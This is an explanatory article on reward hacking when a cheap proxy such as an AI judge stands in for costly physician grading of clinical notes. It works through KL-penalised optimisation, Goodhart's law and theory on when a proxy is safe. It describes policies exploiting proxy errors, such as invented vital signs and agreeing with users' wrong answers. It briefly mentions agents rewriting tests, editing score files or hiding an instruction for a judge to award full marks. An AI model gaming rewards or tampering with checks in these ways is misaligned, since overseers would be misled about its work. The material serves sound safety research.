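# Reward hacking when a cheap proxy reward stands in for a costly true reward

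## Training on a cheap reward when the true one is costly

Reward hacking happens when training teaches an AI system to earn a high score without doing the work that its designers wanted the score to measure. Reinforcement learning methods adjust a system over many trials to increase its average score, called the reward. One of the most common causes of reward hacking is cost. Designers may have a way of judging outputs that they trust, such as expert review, but training needs far more judgements than any expert could supply. So they train on something cheaper, such as a model that predicts the expert's verdict, a second AI system that acts as judge, or a suite of automatic tests. Training raises this cheaper score. Whether quality also improves depends on how well the score tracks it on the outputs that training ends up producing, which may be quite unlike the outputs anyone checked.

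### A model that drafts clinical notes

A language model that drafts notes for patients' records from transcripts of medical appointments could write a vast number of notes for any one transcript. Some are more probable than others, and training changes those probabilities. The *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. The *reference policy* is the model before any optimisation against the proxy reward.

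A physician can grade the draft note after reading it and the transcript. That grade is the *true reward*, the score the designers care about. An AI judge, a second language model with a grading rubric in its instructions, can score the same draft almost at once. Its score is the *proxy reward*, the score that training pushes up. Each physician verdict is a *true-reward label*, which can be a score for one draft or a choice between two. The *label budget* is the number of these labels the designers can afford. Here it might be a few dozen, while the judge scores thousands of drafts.

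Clinicians take much longer than an AI judge to grade a text. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied a related task, grading AI-written summaries of a patient's earlier records. Clinicians took about ten minutes per summary, while the best AI judge took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. At the clinicians' pace, a physician could label 48 drafts in an eight-hour day, far fewer than training uses. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tuned a language model against a learned reward in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a run used two million outputs. Labelling that many at ten minutes each would take about 333,000 hours of physician time.

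The cheap judge's grades can also agree closely with human grades. Croxford and colleagues compared the median grade from seven human evaluators with the median from seven runs of the judge and found an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the summaries came from three language models that had not been trained to score well with this judge, so the figure measures agreement only on text that was not optimized for it. Even for such text, the result may not hold in other settings. The *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* tested six openly available models as judges of German clinical documents. Replacing the expert panel with these models reversed the winner in 41.7% of pairwise comparisons, and the models missed 10.2% of clinical errors.

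Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, set up the problem in these terms, with a costly true reward, a cheap judge, a base model and *n* expert labels. Note drafting is one of their experiments, and they give a lawyer's check of a legal brief as another example of a costly reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat reward models fitted to human preferences, AI judges and automatic checkers such as unit tests all as imperfect stand-ins for what the designers want. Even unit tests, which seem the most objective of these, are imperfect because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on cases that nobody wrote a test for.

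### Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward model is a proxy that designers fit to human judgements. They usually collect these judgements as comparisons, because people are bad at scoring consistently. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that labellers struggled to draw fine distinctions when asked for an absolute score, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

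Suppose a physician sees two drafts, A and B, of the same note and picks one. The reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, gives each draft a score r. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper, turns the two scores into a predicted probability:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

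If two drafts have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being picked. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring draft's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If the model gave 88% to the draft the physician picked, the loss is about 0.13; if it gave that draft only 12%, the loss is about 2.1.

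This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If one note scores seven and another scores five, the model predicts that people will prefer the first, but the seven doesn't show that the note is good. The evidence for that prediction comes from whichever pairs people happened to compare.

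### The 2017 experiments

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this approach practical for modern reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without showing them the game score or any other built-in reward. People gave feedback on under 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and a learned reward model supplied the rest.

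Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the agent acted, and a standard algorithm adjusted its policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicted. In the second, the system picked pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked a person which looked better. In the third, the reward model was fitted to all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley-Terry formula with an added 10% chance that the person answered at random. Without that addition, the formula implies that mistakes disappear as the difference in reward between two clips grows, but people still make occasional mistakes when the difference is large.

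Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds, so a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. These environments do have a true reward function, which was hidden from the agent, so the researchers could check the results against it. On the simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned substantially on most of the seven games and beat agents trained on the true reward on some, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

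In one control experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had been trained only on comparisons of early, clumsy play, and the policy later found a style of play that earned high predicted reward but little true reward. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

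### The objective, and the penalty for moving away

Ziegler and colleagues carried the method over to language models, starting from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used 5,000 human comparisons for each of two tasks in which the model continued a passage in a given style, and 60,000 for summarisation. They also gave the objective the form that most later work has kept. Writing π for the policy, π₀ for the reference policy and r for the proxy reward, training looks for the π that maximises

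average of r over outputs from π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is a penalty, weighted by β, for diverging from the reference policy. It is there because a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. They also used it to preserve variety in the outputs and to keep the text coherent, which mattered because they had asked their labellers to judge style. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used a penalty of this kind in 2026.

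Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's notes contain an invented blood-pressure reading, training raises this to 50%, and nothing else about the notes changes. Notes with an invented reading become 50 times as probable, and the natural logarithm of 50 is 3.91. The other notes fall from 99% to 50%, a log ratio of −0.68. Each kind makes up half of the new outputs, so the divergence is the plain average of 3.91 and −0.68, about 1.61.

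The same example gives a feel for how the objective strikes its balance. Let the AI judge score notes with an invented reading 0.46 points higher than other notes, perhaps because its rubric rewards recorded vital signs, and let β be 0.1. Moving from 1% to 50% raises the average proxy reward by 0.49 × 0.46, or about 0.23. The penalty for the move is 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.16. The move pays. It is in fact the best move available, because the objective has an exact solution:

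π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

The new probability of each output y is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.46 in proxy reward multiplies the odds by e^4.6, roughly 99, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into even odds. A smaller β makes the factor steeper, so the policy shifts further towards outputs with a high proxy reward. Researchers call this more *optimisation pressure* and often measure it by the KL divergence that the policy has reached. The penalty is the same for a shift towards better notes as for an equally large shift towards worse ones.

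Computing the penalty exactly would require summing over every possible note, which is infeasible, so training code samples notes from the current policy instead. At each token (a word or piece of a word), it subtracts the log-probability under the reference policy from the log-probability under the current one. This spreads the penalty over the tokens, and the code adds the reward model's score at the end of the note.

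### A reward that is correct and merely expensive

In the clinical case, the physician's grade is assumed to be correct, so any error lies in the proxy. If the designers could afford a grade for every draft, they would train on the grades directly and avoid the problem. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a related approach, does train directly on the few true evaluations available. How many labels are needed, and on which outputs, to keep the proxy's errors from doing harm is a question of economics as much as of machine learning.

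Human labels are not always a reliable measure of the true reward. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and the human labellers liked the results very much. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing among four summaries, the researchers agreed with the hired labellers 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. If labellers reward the wrong thing, collecting more of their labels will train the model to do it more thoroughly. This differs from the problem of a costly true reward because there is no correct reward to consult, so a larger label budget does not solve it.

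Experimenters can make the assumption true by defining the true reward themselves. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labeller with a classifier that rated how positive a text was, and they defined its ratings as the true reward. With between 20,000 and 60,000 queries to the classifier, they trained a policy nearly as good as one with unlimited access to it. However, a classifier's ratings may be easier to learn than a physician's.

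An agent can also tamper with the reward signal itself. A coding agent can rewrite the tests it has to pass, and a note-drafting agent can change its scores if it has access to the file where they are stored. Wang and colleagues count tampering as reward hacking, but at a separate level from exploiting the judge's blind spots. It calls for different defences, such as keeping the agent away from the file. The boundary between the two levels is not perfectly sharp. A draft note with a hidden instruction for the AI judge to award full marks exploits an error in how the judge reads, without altering the judge, and a physician who labelled that draft would expose the error. However, an agent that can plan ahead might exploit an error in a single harmful act before anyone has labelled anything like it.

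### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Researchers define "reward hacking" differently. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it relative to a reference policy. The proxy correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimisation breaks that correlation and produces a policy that gets less true reward than the reference policy.

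*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may do very well on new examples, as measured by the proxy reward.

Overoptimisation can occur without reward hacking in the stricter sense. Suppose physicians would grade the notes at 6.0 out of 10 on average before training, 7.0 halfway through and 6.4 at the end, while the AI judge's score climbs throughout. The second half of the run is overoptimisation, but the final policy still beats the reference policy, so it doesn't meet the stricter definition of reward hacking. It would if the final grade were 5.5. The judge's score could rise in the same way in both runs, so distinguishing them would require physicians' labels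 on the later notes.

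## How optimisation moves a policy to where the proxy is wrong

Training against a judge can be dangerous even if it misgrades only one draft note in a hundred, because training raises the probability of whatever the judge scores highly, including notes it scores highly by mistake. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective shows how quickly such notes can become common.

### Deriving the optimal policy

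Dandapanthula and colleagues write the weight on the KL penalty as 1/β, so that a larger β means more optimisation pressure. This makes the formulas simpler, and β has this meaning from here on. The penalty weight of 0.1 in the blood-pressure example becomes β = 10. In this notation, the objective is

average of r over outputs from π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The proxy reward r(y) equals (1/β) × ln e^(βr(y)), so both terms are averages of logarithms over the new policy's outputs, and they combine into one:

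(1/β) × average of ln[π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / π(y)]

The quantity on top of the fraction isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives one:

π_β(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) over all outputs

In terms of π_β, the objective is (1/β) × ln Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is largest when π equals π_β. Researchers call π_β an exponential tilt of the reference policy.

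Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same formula by calculus. At the optimum, an output's proxy reward minus (1/β) × ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] is the same for every output. If this quantity were higher for one output than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares the result to the logit models economists use for choices between options, where a single parameter sets how strongly choices concentrate on the best-scoring option.

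The formula gives zero probability to any output that the reference policy would never produce. This restricts language models very little, because they give almost any text some probability, even if it is extremely small. Real training only approximates the formula.

Z cancels when we compare two outputs, a and b:

odds of a against b after training = odds before × e^(β × (r(a) − r(b)))

Suppose the proxy overrates a kind of output that has probability ε under the reference policy, scoring it γ points above everything else. Optimisation multiplies the odds of that output by e^(βγ), so it becomes more likely than not once β exceeds (1/γ) × ln((1 − ε)/ε). The invented blood-pressure readings appeared in 1% of notes under the reference policy, so they reached even odds when βγ was 4.6. If they had been a hundred times rarer, βγ would have had to be 9.2, which takes only twice the optimisation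 pressure β for the same γ.

Dandapanthula and colleagues computed a tilt exactly for a real language model, Qwen3.8-27B. The model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and the judge was instructed to reward agreement with the user. The researchers allowed only two outputs per question, the correct answer and the user's, so they could read the probabilities directly from the model. The model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% of the time at β = 4.

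### An example with three answers

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question: a poor one with a true reward of 0, a good one with a true reward of 1, and an exploit with a true reward of −1. The proxy scores the poor and good answers correctly but gives the exploit a reward of 2. The reference policy assigns a probability of 0.495 to each of the first two answers and 0.01 to the exploit.

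This proxy looks good on the reference policy's answers. The proxy and the true reward each have a variance of 0.270, and their covariance is 0.225, so their correlation is 0.225/0.270, or about 0.83.

At β = 1.5, the tilt multiplies the poor answer's probability by e^0 = 1, the good answer's by e^1.5 = 4.48 and the exploit's by e^3 = 20.09. The results are 0.495, 2.218 and 0.201, which add up to Z = 2.914. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.170, 0.761 and 0.069. The mean true reward is then 0.761 − 0.069 = 0.69, and the mean proxy reward is 0.761 + 2 × 0.069 = 0.90. Each answer's log probability ratio is β times its proxy reward minus ln Z, so the KL divergence is 1.5 × 0.90 − ln 2.914, or about 0.28. The same steps give the other rows:

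| β | Poor | Good | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 17.0% | 76.1% | 6.9% | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 10.5% | 77.8% | 11.6% | 1.01 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 68.7% | 27.9% | 1.24 | 0.41 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.9% | 47.1% | 52.0% | 1.51 | −0.05 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.0% | 10.9% | 89.0% | 1.89 | −0.78 | 3.83 |

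At first, probability moves mostly from the poor answer to the good one, so true reward rises. The exploit gains on the good answer as fast as the good answer gains on the poor one, but it starts out 49.5 times rarer, so its effect shows later. Once the poor answer is rare, proxy reward can rise much further only if exploits replace good answers. True reward peaks near β = 1.5 and drops below its starting value at about β = 2.8. Between those points the policy is overoptimised but not yet reward hacking in the stricter sense of *Correlated Proxies*. Strong pressure does no harm in itself, since training on the true reward at β = 4 would produce the good answer 98% of the time.

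Differentiating the tilt formula with respect to β explains the shape of the two reward curves. The slope of the mean proxy reward equals the variance of the proxy reward under the current policy, so it can't be negative. The slope of the mean true reward equals the covariance of the two rewards under that policy, which is positive at first, almost zero at β = 1.5 and negative afterwards. The correlation between the two rewards falls from 0.83 at the start to −0.96 at β = 4, because by then nearly all the answers are either good ones or exploits, and the proxy ranks exploits above good answers.

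*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold, and presents a theorem that the slope of true reward changes sign at most once as optimisation strengthens. The three-answer example fits that pattern, but not every exponential tilt does. Suppose there is a fourth answer with a reference probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of 1. True reward still rises and then falls, but at very high β the policy shifts to the fourth answer and true reward rises again. A fall in true reward is therefore a good reason to stop training, but it doesn't prove that true reward would stay lower under stronger optimisation.

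### What held-out accuracy can guarantee

Designers normally check a proxy on held-out data, meaning labelled outputs they did not use to build it. These outputs usually come from the reference policy or something close to it. The proxy in the three-answer example would do very well on such a check. Among random pairs of answers that differ in true reward, it picks the better answer 96% of the time. A physician who spent a day grading 48 randomly drawn answers would have a 62% chance of seeing no exploit, in which case the proxy would look perfect.

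A short calculation shows how much a check like this can promise about the optimised policy. Let e(y) be the size of the proxy's error on output y, ignoring its sign. Then

average of e under π
= sum of π(y) × e(y)
= sum of π₀(y) × [π(y)/π₀(y)] × e(y)
≤ (largest value of π(y)/π₀(y)) × average of e under π₀

Statisticians call this rewriting a change of measure. In the example, the proxy is wrong only on the exploit, by 3 points, so its average error under the reference policy is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. At β = 4, the exploit's probability has risen from 1% to 52%, a ratio of 52, which is the largest for any output. The inequality therefore limits the average error under the new policy to at most 52 × 0.03 = 1.56. The actual average error, 0.52 × 3 = 1.56, equals this bound because all of the proxy's error is on the output whose probability grew by the largest factor.

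The guarantee weakens fast as the policy moves away from the reference. The KL divergence is the average log probability ratio, and the largest log ratio can't be below the average, so the largest ratio is at least e^KL. At a KL divergence of 10, that is at least 22,000. Even if the proxy's average error on reference outputs were 0.001, the inequality would allow an average error of 22 on the policy's outputs, so it guarantees nothing when grades run from 0 to 10.

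That is a worst case, and many proxies will do better. Suppose the proxy gave the exploit −4 instead of 2. It would still be wrong by 3 points on 1% of answers, so its average held-out error would be the same. But training would make the exploit rarer, and at β = 4 the policy would give the good answer 98% of the time. Average error doesn't distinguish a proxy that underrates bad outputs from one that overrates them, but only overrating leads the policy towards those outputs.

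### Selecting for random error

This kind of failure is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of the law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four variants by mechanism: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

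Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for high proxy scores also selects for errors that raise those scores. Suppose a judge's score for each note is the true grade plus a random error, each with a standard deviation of one point. A note that scores two points above the mean then has an expected true grade only one point above the mean, and the other point comes from error. This happens even though the judge is unbiased and has seen many similar notes.

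Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, also widely known as the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that we should expect the option with the highest estimate to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

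Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a small Qwen model proposed four new versions of its instructions for a task such as sorting questions by type or solving school maths problems. The program kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of selection items. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on a separate set of 600 items. Although both sets held the same kinds of item, the score on the selection items was too high by the end of a run. When there were only 16 of these items, it overstated real accuracy by between 13 and 20 points. With 256 of them, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points.

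Their formula for a single round on fresh items shows where the overstatement comes from. Suppose the candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each measurement adds independent noise with the same standard deviation. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of 7.1 points. With four candidates, the highest measured effect exceeds the group's average by about 1.03 standard deviations, or 7.3 points. Noise makes up half of the variance, so only half of that lead is real. More test items reduce the noise, and more candidates increase the expected lead.

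With normally distributed noise, a higher score still indicates higher true quality, but the gain is smaller than the score suggests. In the example of the notes, each extra point from the judge corresponds to an average gain of half a point in true quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this the weak form of the law. It also shows that noise alone can produce the strong form. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in true quality, proxy and true reward become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options.

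Ordinary noise can also do harm if most candidates are worse than what they would replace. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of the proposals in Hu and Tang's experiments improved on the current instructions. If all candidates are equally harmful, every change the program accepts is a mistake that it records as a gain. Hu and Tang saw a decline of this kind in their exploratory runs, but it did not recur in the larger, pre-registered study.

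### Extrapolating to unfamiliar outputs

The proxy overrates the exploit in the three-answer example every time, and the exploit is a kind of answer that the reference policy rarely gives. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart. Selecting for a high score leads into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation.

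Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the relationship between the proxy and the true reward can fail. The proxy may rest on a simplification that was accurate enough over the ordinary range, like a straight line fitted to a gentle curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. Zhao gives an example of the first kind in language models. Annotators often prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications, so a reward model learns that length predicts preference. The policy then writes needlessly long answers, where length no longer predicts preference.

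Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, constructed a case with no noise. Suppose a drug's benefit rises in a straight line with the dose, reaches a peak of 1 at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops steeply to zero at the maximum. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly assigned doses fits a straight line through the origin, with a mean squared error of only about 0.003. Because the line keeps rising, the analyst recommends the maximum dose and predicts a benefit of 0.995, but the actual benefit at that dose is zero.

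A second sample of data would not help the analyst, because it would produce the same line. A fresh sample can therefore help distinguish the two sources of error. Random errors differ between independent samples, so a fresh sample corrects the winner's estimate. Hu and Tang could remove the average bias from a run's reported gain by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items not used for selection, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A fresh sample from the same source does not correct a systematic error on rare outputs. A second reward model trained on new comparisons of the reference policy's outputs may well share the first one's errors on outputs that policy rarely produces, so agreement between the two models is weak evidence that the optimised policy is good.

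This problem is easy to overlook. Bastani and colleagues surveyed 55 papers in *Management Science* that used a model fitted to data to choose better decisions, and 53 of them also used such a model to estimate the benefit. They then simulated assigning refugees to cities under conditions in which no assignment rule could beat chance. The standard method still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%.

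The two sources also need different corrections. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian statistics can shrink a high score towards the average by the right amount. This corrects the estimate, but an inexact proxy will still sometimes rank the wrong output first. Extrapolation error is much harder to correct this way, because the labelled outputs contain little or no information about how large the error is elsewhere. In a traffic simulation in *Correlated Proxies*, the reward-hacking policy made cars stop indefinitely on motorway on-ramps. Human drivers, whom the reference policy imitated, rarely do that, so the proxy's error on this behaviour could not be estimated from their driving.

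Manheim and Garrabrant's other two variants do not arise from selection alone. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) expected causal effects to closely resemble regressional ones in their experiments with reward models. They did not expect adversarial effects, because they judged their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that their results might not carry over to models that could.

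### The difference from ordinary covariate shift

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs differs from the training data, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, a hospital might train a model on data from middle-aged patients and then use it on older ones. Zhao describes the proxy problem as the alignment analogue of covariate shift, with the added difficulty that the new distribution keeps changing as optimisation gets stronger.

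A further difference is that nobody picked the older patients because the model was wrong about them. It may overestimate the risk for some and underestimate it for others, and the errors may partly cancel. An optimised policy gets its new distribution from the proxy's own scores. If we write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, the factor in the tilt formula splits in two:

e^(β × proxy reward) = e^(β × true reward) × e^(β × error)

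So training on the proxy is like training on the true reward and then tilting the policy again towards outputs that the proxy scores too high. In the three-answer example, the proxy scores the exploit 3 points too high. At β = 4, this error multiplies the exploit's odds by e^12, or about 163,000. Without the error, the exploit would make up fewer than one in 100,000 of the policy's answers.

An ordinary shift, such as new questions, might also make exploits more common. If the reference policy then produced them 5% of the time, the proxy's average error would rise from 0.03 to 0.15 and stay there. Under optimisation the error keeps rising, reaching 1.56 at β = 4 and 2.67 at β = 6.

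Optimisation also makes the proxy's error easier to find, provided someone looks at the new outputs. A physician who reads 48 answers from the reference policy has a 38% chance of seeing at least one exploit. That chance rises to 97% with 48 answers from the policy at β = 1.5, where true reward is at its peak.

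## When a proxy is safe to optimise, in theory

A proxy can score 99% of the reference policy's answers correctly and still misdirect training, so researchers have looked for stronger conditions that would make a proxy safe. They disagree about what "safe" should mean. Skalse and colleagues compare every possible pair of policies. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, follow the sequence of policies that training produces. *Correlated Proxies* compares the policy at the end of training with the reference policy.

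### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if there are two policies where one has the higher average proxy reward and the other has the higher average true reward. A pair that ties on either reward doesn't count. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward. The researchers chose this strict condition because nobody can reliably predict which policies a training run will pass through.

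Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner when clean. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot always follows a fixed plan. The kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms, so no plan with a higher proxy score leaves the owner worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

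The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing gets an average of 0.5 points under both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 points under the proxy and 1 point under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

This happens because a policy's average total reward is linear in what Skalse and colleagues call visit counts. An agent's visit count for an action in a given state is the expected number of times it takes that action there, with later visits usually counting for less. The policy's average total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of each visit count times the reward for that action in that state. For a model that gives one answer to one question, the visit counts are the probabilities of the answers.

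Unless it is constant, a linear function rises fastest in one direction, which is the same everywhere. If the proxy and the true reward rise fastest in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, so the proxy ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. Over all stochastic policies, meaning those that can choose at random, a proxy is therefore unhackable only in the trivial cases where one of the rewards is constant or both rise fastest in exactly the same direction and so rank all policies identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general version that also covers errors in an agent's model of its environment.

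A proxy can fail this test even if it ranks all individual answers correctly. Suppose the true reward is 0 for a poor answer, 0.5 for a padded answer and 1 for a good answer, and the proxy differs only in giving the padded answer 0.51. A policy that always gives the padded answer has a proxy reward of 0.51 and a true reward of 0.5. A policy that gives the good answer 50.5% of the time, and the poor one otherwise, averages 0.505 on both. The proxy therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order, although choosing the wrong one would lower the true reward by only 0.005.

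### Restricting the policies

Skalse and colleagues showed that the result still holds if we try to exclude policies that no sensible training run would produce, by considering only policies within some margin of the best one or only policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. Both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set, which is enough for the proof.

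Finite sets of policies, such as the robot's eight fixed cleaning plans, are different because their members have no arbitrarily close neighbours. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any true reward and any finite set, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't reproduce the true ranking. Their proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, and the reward at the first tie is such a proxy.

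*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds to the original theorem the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of only two policies, for example, always lie on one line. If one of the two is truly better, any proxy that isn't constant across the two either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

The theorem for finite sets is of limited help to designers. It applies to choosing among a few saved versions of a model, but training usually adjusts probabilities continuously, so it isn't confined to a finite set of policies. The theorem also shows only that a safe proxy exists, and the proof constructs one from the true reward, which designers don't have the resources to compute.

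A more practical relaxation is to ignore small disagreements, which Skalse and colleagues suggested and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* worked out for learned models of an environment. The same reasoning applies to rewards. Suppose the average proxy reward is within 0.5 points of the average true reward for every policy. Then one policy can't score more than 0.5 points above another on the proxy and more than 0.5 points below it on the true reward, because the errors on the two policies would have to total more than one point. However, this requires a limit on the error for every policy, which labels on the reference policy's outputs can't provide.

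Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward even though training on the proxy is unlikely to find them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change, so its reward can safely leave that out. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy is not certain to be hacked. They show that safety cannot be guaranteed in general, but they do not estimate how likely harm is or how bad it would be.

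### Why true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues used the same visit counts to explain the typical pattern of overoptimisation. The visit counts of all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that can have many dimensions. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. For one question with three possible answers, the polytope is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives one particular answer.

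They measure a proxy's quality by the angle between the proxy and the true reward, after removing any part of each reward that no change of policy can affect. With one question, that means subtracting the average from each set of scores. Suppose the poor, good and padded answers still have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5, but a much worse proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting the averages gives (−0.5, 0.5, 0) for the true reward and (−1, 0, 1) for the proxy. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, so the angle is 60 degrees.

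Suppose training starts from equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first, padded answers replace poor ones while the share of good answers stays the same. This raises true reward, because a padded answer is better than a poor one. Once the poor answers are gone, the policy is on an edge of the triangle, and the proxy can rise further only if padded answers replace good ones.

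| Stage | Poor | Good | Padded | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| No poor answers left | 0% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 0.50 |

True reward can also rise and then fall in larger problems. If the angle between the rewards is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the polytope, true reward must rise at first. When the path reaches a side of the polytope, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower true reward. Each later turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, so a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues. A smaller angle between the rewards makes a fall less likely.

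Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such falls are in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. For each environment, they drew a true reward at random and tried ten proxies at increasing distances from it. True reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Because the rewards were random, this figure does not estimate how often a learned reward model or an AI judge would fail.

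The path also depends on the training method. In the earlier three-answer example, where the exploit had a true reward of −1, the angle is 120 degrees, so moving straight in the proxy's direction would lower true reward from the first step. Training with a KL penalty raised true reward at first because it multiplies each answer's existing probability, and the exploit started at only 1%.

### A stopping rule and its price

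If designers know that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, they can stop training before true reward has a chance to fall. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop before the first step for which

(gain in mean proxy reward) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin(θ) × (length of the proxy)

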